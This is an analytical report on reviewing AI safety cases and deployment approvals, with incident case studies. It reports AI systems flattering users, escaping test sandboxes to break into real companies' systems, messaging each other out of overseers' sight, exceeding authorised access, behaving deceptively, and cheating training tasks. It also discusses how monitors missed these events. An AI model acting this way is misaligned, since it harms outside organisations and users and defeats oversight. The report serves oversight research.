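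This description comes from Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They were studying a safety case that DeepMind researchers had published in 2025 for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its argument has three steps:

1. To cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own, an AI system needs two abilities: stealth at the level of the best humans, and a basic awareness of its own situation.
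2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm in this way.

The conclusion follows if the first two steps are true, so the reviewers had to find out how well the paper supported them.

Six people spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Their backgrounds included system safety, machine learning, AI evaluation and governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. They followed a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers look for "defeaters", or doubts that could change the conclusion.

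Each reviewer first read the paper alone and wrote down concerns. The team then examined what the safety case covered, made its own list of ways a model used inside Google might cause severe harm, and compared its list with DeepMind's reasoning. Two members each checked every step of one branch of the argument and criticised each other's work. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the model.

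The reviewers drew up their own list of risks, which made them less dependent on DeepMind's, much as an independent double check makes a nurse less dependent on a colleague's work. They also tried to show that the system was unsafe, which is close to what the UK Ministry of Defence means by challenging a safety case in an attempt to refute it.

#### Terms that could mean several things

The safety case did not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind researchers had described it as harm serious enough to significantly affect humanity, and said society should decide what qualifies. The reviewers defined it themselves as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties.

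"Internal deployment" was unclear too. It might mean that a few research teams used the model, or that it was available across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Gmail. The paper also did not specify whether the "AI model" included tools, long-term memory or safeguards. A test of a model without tools may reveal little about the same model with access to a company's software.

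The safety case also did not explain how long it would remain valid. This matters because its argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, including a good understanding of its own situation. Developers want models to have this understanding because it makes them more useful, so the company may be working to develop it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that such a case state what observations would make it invalid.

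#### A label where the evidence should be

The reviewers found the weakest support for DeepMind's premise that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally skilled at avoiding detection. DeepMind argued that the same would hold for an AI system under comparable oversight. DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had worked in the past, which they called an intuitive analogy.

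A reviewer who checked only that the evidence section was filled in would have passed this premise, because finding the problem required reading the section.

The analogy is weak in some respects because an AI system can work faster than people and produce more than anyone can check, and many copies of it may make the same mistake at once. DeepMind acknowledged several doubts about oversight in its paper. It expected the safety case to hold for the near future despite them, but did not estimate how much risk remained.

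The reviewers also looked for real cases in which someone had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

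These examples weaken the premise less than they seem to. Both were accidents, while the safety case concerns an AI system that secretly pursues its own goals. Knight Capital's loss was also well below the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. But the CrowdStrike accident shows that ordinary controls can let through a single change with enormous consequences. A defender of the safety case could reply that it never claimed to cover accidents, but the paper did not define its scope, so nobody can tell whether that reply is right.

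#### What the tests could prove

DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks designed to reveal stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in real use.

A reviewer who checks only a model's test score will not see how strongly it supports the claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. In an example with invented numbers, someone starts out thinking the model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it, and a model that lacks it fails the test 95 per cent of the time. If a model that has the ability fails only 10 per cent of the time, a failed test raises the probability that the ability is missing from 50 to 90 per cent. If the test resembles real work so little that a model with the ability would fail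 half the time, the same result raises the probability only to 66 per cent.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues did not assign probabilities to their own judgement, because these would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise a useful discipline but did not find its outputs directly useful.

#### What the review leaves unknown

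The reviewers studied DeepMind's safety framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro but could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model. The safety case may have been exploratory research. The reviewers judged it by the standard a deployment decision would require, so many of the gaps matter much less if it was only research.

The review also does not show how well DeepMind reviews its models internally. The company clarified one claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise relied on published documents. DeepMind could have a detailed hazard analysis, a definition of severe harm and a list of the teams using the model without having published them. The review gives no evidence that anybody at DeepMind approved a document without reading it.

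Nobody knows how many of the objections were correct. The reviewers had set out to find faults, and delaying a sound model would not have hurt them. A second team working separately would have helped to show which objections depended on who was reviewing. The reviewers praised the paper for being unusually open about its argument and its doubts, and thought its gaps were typical of the field. They would have had much less to criticise from a developer that published only its conclusion.

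### What a completeness check would have caught

Several of the reviewers' objections did not require any knowledge of AI. The table divides the main ones by whether someone with a good checklist could have raised them.

| Problem in the safety case | Would a completeness check find it? |
|---|---|
| It does not name the decision it supports | Yes |
| It does not define "severe harm" | Yes |
| It does not describe the system or where the company will use it | Yes |
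| It does not state how long it remains valid | Yes |
| The evidence for the premise about employees is an analogy | No, because the evidence has a label |
| The sources on situational awareness support a weaker claim | No, because the paper cites sources |
| The tests are weak evidence about real use | No, because the results are there |

A developer could therefore save its reviewers a lot of work by requiring a complete file before review begins, as the FDA does for medical devices. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues similarly suggest that, if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing information. Instead they spent part of their four person-months building their own substitutes for it.

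A company may wrongly treat the completeness check as the whole review. If the only requirement is that a definition of severe harm exists, almost any number will satisfy it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision, and warn that AI developers could produce such cases without meaning to. They do not accuse researchers of writing empty documents, and they recognise that the field's testing methods are rigorous.

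Their main complaint is that developers write the safety case too late. In other engineering fields, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through decisions they take throughout its development, and the tests at the end are one part of the evidence. Much of the research on AI safety cases describes a document written once the model exists, to justify deploying it. By then the reviewer can do little about decisions made during training.

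Feakins and colleagues also found a structural fault in one published template. The template cites evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument for why that evidence is enough. The Military Aviation Authority complained of the same fault in aircraft safety cases. A reviewer using a checklist could notice that the argument was missing, but only an expert could judge whether the argument was sound.

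Other critics doubt that safety cases are the right tool. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Haddon-Cave had a similar worry when he proposed the name "Risk Cases". Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development, so the objection applies to badly made ones.

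Both sides could be right, because a safety case can either organise the evidence or substitute for it, and the two may look much the same from outside. A developer could find out which it has by asking what changed because of the safety case. If writing it led someone to run another test, restrict the model's access or delay a release, it did more than record a decision the company had already made.

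### What METR could see

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has had better access to Anthropic's documents than the outside team had to DeepMind's. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. For that review, METR had access to unpublished material: five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

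The internal review is probably the most unusual of these. An outsider who reads only the finished report cannot see which objections the company's staff raised, or whether anyone answered them. METR also tries to mark where unpublished evidence influenced its conclusions, so readers can see which judgements they have to take on trust.

Reviewing one section of a report does not catch errors in the others, however. Anthropic later discovered that its February report had overlooked the platforms on which outside contractors rated its models, where its filters against biological weapons had been off for months. It then raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. METR's review covered the section on automated research, not biological weapons, so it could hardly have been expected to find the omission.

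An omission of this kind is hard to spot for any reviewer who starts from the report, because all its claims about the filters could have been true of the products it covered. A reviewer would have needed a list of every place where people could use the models, and to ask about any missing from the report.

### A Claude model reviews a report on Claude models

For its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic tried a reviewer with much wider access, its own Claude Mythos 5 model. The Next Web reports that the model, with access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, took 24 minutes to check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew.

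It began with a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic’s assessment of Claude models". It described the section it had examined as candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the report relied, had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
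- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how well its models were aligned, although it could have published a less specific description.

The leak matters because a model that has seen a test during training may do well on it without having the ability the test is meant to measure. An outsider with only the report could not have known that the mechanism kept failing, so for this kind of flaw, 24 minutes with the internal records may be more useful than several months with the published document.

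The conflict of interest is serious, though. Any hidden fault in Claude models could affect both the systems under review and the reviewer, which would be a common-cause failure. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem in its policy, warning that once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, people should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

The model's criticisms are easier to trust than its praise. Anthropic's staff can check whether the mechanism failed, regardless of who pointed it out, but to confirm that the report was "largely faithful" they would have to go through the records again themselves. A developer could use a model this way to find leads for human reviewers without counting its approval as one of the required sign-offs.

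Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report anyway. That is close to an override, though a mild one, because Anthropic also published the criticisms, and readers could take them into account.

The same review gives some evidence that the people approving the report checked more than whether it was complete. It revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the rating for misalignment risk. Anthropic raised it from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The approvers had apparently considered how reliable those arguments were, as well as their conclusion.

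In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the sceptical blogger thezvi found the detailed August report more revealing than expected, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders have to presume this because they cannot search the company's records. The report is also 186 pages long, which takes more than six hours to read at two minutes a page.

### Safety cases before a training run continues

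A review just before release comes too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use. OpenAI's rules for Critical models already require safeguards during development. In August 2026 the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, with measures for each.

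A developer could go further and require a safety case before a large training run may continue. This would answer part of the complaint by Feakins and colleagues, because reviewers could still influence how the company builds the model. But the company would also have a new document to approve, and would be under strong pressure to approve it quickly.

A safety case for a frontier AI system would be hard to make convincing. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined a small part of an argument that an AI system could not help with serious cyberattacks. The part had seven components, and the conclusion held only if all seven did. If the components are independent, a reviewer who wants to be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion has to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each one (0.993^7 is about 0.95). A reviewer who is 95 per cent confident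 in each can be only about 70 per cent confident in the conclusion.

Adding independent reviewers helps an approval chain catch flaws. But an argument of this type fails if any one of its components is wrong, so it gets weaker as components are added. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that making several different arguments for the same claim could help. Even so, a reviewer with one afternoon would do better to challenge the component that looks weakest than to confirm that all seven are present.

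In a safety case for a training run, the part most likely to fail is probably any claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, because training is meant to make the model more capable. The safety case should specify in advance which test results would stop the run and how often the developer will repeat the tests. A reviewer could then check specific facts, such as whether the company tested the model again after a week and what it found. The company should also name someone who can stop the run without first persuading the executives who want it finished.

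Drafters should also have to answer the reviewers' objections. A stricter rule than Anthropic's would require a written response to each objection before anyone approved the document, and would let the reviewer record whether the response was adequate. Approvers could still override objections, but the overrides would be visible. The developer could also occasionally plant an error in the safety case to find out whether the reviewers were reading it at all.

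Finding enough time for the review would be the hardest part. A single round of comments on DeepMind's safety case took three months, and a developer is unlikely to leave its computers idle for that long. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues leave open whether a faster review is possible and whether reviewers should join earlier in development. If reviewers joined while the company was still planning the training run, they could examine most of the argument before any delay became expensive. Once training was under way, they would need to check only the latest test results.

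## Incident reports, surveys and audits of AI deployment approvals

A developer's published rules describe how it intends to approve a model, but its staff may act differently when a launch is near. Incidents give some idea of what staff actually do, because companies facing criticism sometimes explain who checked what, though these explanations leave a lot out.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered people

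On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had been through.

| Stage | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
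| Expert testing | How the model felt to use, after long conversations with it | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly whether a malicious user could do harm with it, and its answers on subjects such as suicide | Not disclosed |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these stages included a specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Staff had been discussing this risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had not made that work part of the release process or explicitly asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy. The hospital's test report had the same kind of gap because it was missing kidney patients.

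OpenAI then had to choose between good metrics and testers' vague unease. It launched the update because users liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". It has not disclosed who made the decision, how many testers were uneasy, or whether anyone asked them what felt off.

This was mainly a missed flaw. The review was not form-only, since the testers had spent a long time using the model. The launch decision also looks a little like an override, but the testers had not clearly identified the flaw, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

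The trial with users was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. One change in the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks made it more agreeable. The trial then used the same kind of rating to judge the result, and a model that has learned to win people's approval will tend to do well on such a test. OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately and each had looked beneficial, but the trouble may have come from combining them.

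The testers' unease was probably not enough to stop the launch, but it was worth investigating. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about eight in ten of the bad ones and three in ten of the good ones. Their unease then raises the chance that an update is bad from 10 to 23 per cent. More than three quarters of the updates that worried them would be fine, so blocking every one would hold back many good updates. But a 23 per cent chance easily justifies spending a few days asking the testers for examples and checking whether other people can reproduce them.

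OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy. These changes should help catch another sycophantic model, but they will do less to catch a flaw nobody has thought to test for, unless the company also takes vague objections more seriously, as it says it will.

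### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the company's chatbots could say on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The document allowed the chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. According to The Decoder, Meta's legal, policy and technology teams and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

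Fox News reported that a Meta spokesperson called the passages erroneous examples and notes that were separate from the company's policies and inconsistent with them, and said Meta had removed them. Neither that statement nor the list of departments shows whether the approvers read the document or what they examined, and at least three explanations for the approval are possible.

The approvers may have read the passages and found them acceptable, which would make this a missed flaw. They may have read the general policies but skipped the hundreds of examples, which would be close to form-only review of the examples. Or somebody may have added the examples after the approval.

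Meta's statement fits the second and third explanations better than the first, but a company has an obvious reason to describe embarrassing rules as mistakes. Whether a passage was a policy or a note also matters little to a child, because the document defined acceptable behaviour for the people who built and trained the chatbots, and they could have followed an example as easily as a rule.

The document's history could settle the question. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, dated 15 August, Josh Hawley (2025), who chairs a US Senate subcommittee on crime, demanded every draft, every version with changes marked, the safety reviews and anything staff had prepared for senior leaders. If the passages were missing from the version the teams approved, someone added them later. If they were there, margin comments might show whether a lawyer had read them.

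Hawley also asked who had decided to remove or revise parts of the standards, and when and why they had done so. An organisation with good approval records could answer these questions quickly.

A separate dispute at Meta looks more like an override. In January 2026, Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex talking chatbots for minors* reported on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit against the company. The state alleges that Meta, driven by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, rejected recommendations from its integrity staff, who work on preventing abuse. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes a message in which an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the leaders of the AI team had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

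If this is accurate, the staff did their job and were overruled, but the evidence is second-hand. Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* notes that Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages. According to an internal summary from February 2024, he wanted fewer restrictions than the safety teams but still wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Meta accuses the state of picking documents selectively. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built parental controls.

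The lawsuit does not help explain the approval of the content standards. Even if a chief executive overruled his staff about one safeguard, that would not show whether four other signatories read a different document before approving it.

### An alert that did not stop a test

The next two cases concern test environments, not approvals to deploy a model. They are relevant because in each, people had to decide whether a risky activity could start or continue, and the companies have disclosed more about those decisions than Meta has about its rules.

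In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Its timeline includes several earlier points at which staff saw signs of trouble:

| Date | What staff saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw a model exchanging messages with others through an internal service, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not disclosed |
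| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that models had taken control of the internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and added restrictions |
| 7 July | Not disclosed | Cybersecurity tests resumed |

The intrusion into Hugging Face began within days of the restart, and OpenAI did not connect its models with it until 20 July.

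The responders on 27 June investigated the alert and found its cause, including the improvised message board. This was a missed flaw because they examined the substance but misjudged how serious it was. Their judgement looks poor in hindsight, but staff were running a test in which models were supposed to attack computers, so suspicious activity may have seemed normal at the time. OpenAI has not disclosed how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, or whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the test themselves.

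The restart on 7 July is harder to classify. OpenAI had fixed the problems its responders found, so some review took place. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the importance of the messages between models, although another team had noticed them in May. There is no sign that anybody removed a warning, as happened in the Robodebt case, but a warning may never have reached those leaders.

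Some OpenAI employees had known about the message board for weeks, although early press accounts suggested otherwise. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), published eight days before the technical report, described the board as unknown to employees. Because some staff did know, OpenAI needed not only better monitoring but also a way to get what they saw to someone who would act on it.

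OpenAI told Fortune that it had always monitored its "highest risk workloads" closely, and that its expanded monitoring would automatically escalate possible problems. Another incident occurred on 20 September, when a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This time the alert led OpenAI to act, though one case is limited evidence.

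### An open door that two companies missed

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. A partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

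The earliest of these three incidents happened in April, but neither company knew about the misconfiguration until late July. Anthropic started its search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The speed of the search suggests that the evidence had been easy to find.

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. It lists checks that could have caught the problem sooner: testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests, and reading the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. Both companies could have done some of these checks. According to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, Irregular usually checks that a fictional target's name does not belong to a real company, but in one case the name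 did.

With two companies involved, each could easily have assumed that the other had checked, like the two F-15 pilots over Iraq. Neither company has disclosed whether its staff made that assumption. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them" (Casar, 2026). He had first asked on 10 August, and complained on 2 September that Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question.

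The record is therefore not enough to tell which of the five routes occurred. If someone signed a statement, without testing, that the environment was sealed, this was form-only review. If a rule required a test and nobody did it, this was a bypass. If no such rule existed, the controls were poorly designed, and all staff may have followed the procedure.

Anthropic's later changes make the last possibility fairly plausible. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its monitoring had especially missed tests run by outside partners, and it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It now asks partners to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. A partner cannot meet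 the second requirement just by attaching a document, unless it fabricates the result.

The incidents are also relevant to release approvals, because they occurred in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. A test like this produces a score and a long transcript of the model's actions. Approvers who see only the score can't tell that the model attacked a real company during the test. An unread transcript is much like the appendix in the hospital's file, though Anthropic has not disclosed what its approvers saw.

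In a later assessment, Anthropic concluded that its audits before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. The audits missed the flaw because of another gap in the tests, as the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. Anthropic said the safeguards on its released models would have blocked most of the behaviour, so the flaw was less dangerous to customers than in the tests.

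The same assessment corrects Anthropic's first account. In July, the company had described the incidents as mainly operational failures, in which the models believed their targets were simulated. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have made such strong claims so early. A company's first explanation of an incident deserves some caution, even when the company is trying to be open.

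### A release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what a user had authorised and for describing the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

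Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not name the evaluations. The model had improved in other ways and was less likely to give up when a task became hard. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers flagged the problems during testing and that the gains did not outweigh them.

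This review was substantive and changed the decision. OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision, or whether the Safety Advisory Group described in its rules took part. The press coverage adds little confirmation because the articles all draw on the same Wall Street Journal report.

The contrast with the GPT-4o update suggests that reviews can improve. In both cases the model had improved in some respects, but some of its behaviour worried the people testing it. In 2025 OpenAI released the update anyway, then promised to let problems such as deception block a launch. In 2026 it blocked one partly for that reason.

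But other things had changed too. The 2026 objection was based on a worse result in two formal evaluations, which is much easier to defend in a meeting than the feeling behind the 2025 objection. OpenAI had also just had a summer of embarrassing incidents, and its chief executive had joined calls for slower development, so another misbehaving model would have hurt the company more than usual. Customers were not left waiting for a first version either, because OpenAI already had a recent model on the market. A better test of the new rule would be a model that easily passed the formal evaluations but still made the testers uneasy.

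Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI was right to shelve the model. It may have been less dangerous than the tests implied, in which case OpenAI rejected a good product. Reviewers who stop a release rarely find out what would have happened if it had gone ahead.

### The incidents by route

The table lists each decision separately because one incident can include several. "Not disclosed" means the published accounts described above do not settle the matter.

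| Decision | Review stages | What reviewers examined | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the GPT-4o update | Automated tests, expert testing, safety tests, trial with users | The model's behaviour, but with no specific test for sycophancy | Missed flaw, with a trace of override |
| Approve Meta's chatbot rules | Legal, policy and technology teams, then the chief ethicist | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
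| Refuse parental controls at Meta | Integrity staff, then company leaders | The risk to minors, according to the state's filing | Override, alleged |
| Continue OpenAI's test on 27 June | Monitoring tool, responders, on-call staff | The activity behind the alert | Missed flaw |
| Resume OpenAI's tests on 7 July | Incident responders; final approver not disclosed | The damage to one internal service | Probably a missed flaw |
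| Run Anthropic's tests in the partner's environment | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Release the Claude models involved | Audits before release; approvers' part not disclosed | The models' behaviour, but not in an exercise of this kind | Missed flaw |
| Release GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests; final approver not disclosed | Whether the model kept to its task and reported honestly on it | None: the review stopped the release |

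Missed flaws are the most common entry, but that partly reflects which companies explained themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic described tests that had missed flaws, and a company looks better admitting to an incomplete test than admitting that nobody read the file. Nobody has disclosed what reviewers examined in the two decisions where they may plausibly have checked only the paperwork.

### How often approvals fail

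We cannot estimate a failure rate from eight decisions that reached the news, for the same reason that we cannot estimate one from inquiries into disasters. OpenAI's record with GPT-4o shows how imprecise a rate based on a few cases can be. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, apparently including the one it withdrew. Even if the other four were fine, one bad update in five is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 0.5 and 72 per cent.

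Anthropic has published a more useful figure, although it comes from an earlier stage than deployment. The company vets the simulated tasks, called training environments, that its models practise on before it uses them. By spring 2026 it was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and reviewed the environments already in use. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, ranging from broken tasks to tasks where a model could cheat.

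Organisations seldom reveal this kind of figure, the share of items in use that are flawed. It doesn't show what share of flaws the original vetting missed, because that also depends on how many flawed environments the vetting rejected. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments in use were flawed. The vetting would have caught 75 per cent of the flawed environments if it had rejected another 300, but only 9 per cent if it had rejected another 10.

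Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. This could be the closest thing to form-only review in any of the developers' accounts, because a reviewer with a long queue might clear a warning without opening the environment. But the reviewer might equally have examined it carefully and got it wrong. Anthropic has not disclosed how often reviewers dismissed correct warnings or what they looked at before doing so. It is making warnings harder to dismiss, which should help in either case but will also slow down the handling of false alarms.

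Its first search of old test records covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. The rate at which staff set up or accepted an unsafe environment could be far higher than this rate of harm, because one wrong setting can affect thousands of runs, most of which do no damage.

The first search also missed a group of transcripts. In August, while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. So the longest delay in noticing an incident was about seven months, more than twice the three months Casar had complained about.

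Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Those four roughly tested the search, as planted flaws would, but four is a small sample. A search that caught each such incident independently with a 50 per cent chance would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. The people who designed the search also knew what those four looked like, so it may be worse at finding incidents of a different kind.

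None of these figures measures form-only review or bypass. A survey could provide fairly direct evidence of bypass by asking managers whether they know of AI systems that went into use without the required approval, but the share of managers who say yes is not the share of deployments that skipped review. If a company deploys 200 systems a year, one skips review and all ten managers hear about it, then 100 per cent of managers know of a bypass but only 0.5 per cent of deployments involved one. If ten systems skip review and nobody finds out, no manager will report a bypass.

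Asking reviewers about form-only review is harder, because they would have to admit to it, and some would not realise they do it. Someone who spent an hour confirming that every section of a safety report was complete may sincerely believe she reviewed it. It would probably work better to ask reviewers which figure they recalculated in the last report, or when they last sent a file back for weak evidence rather than missing material. An auditor would still need to check a sample of the answers against the files.
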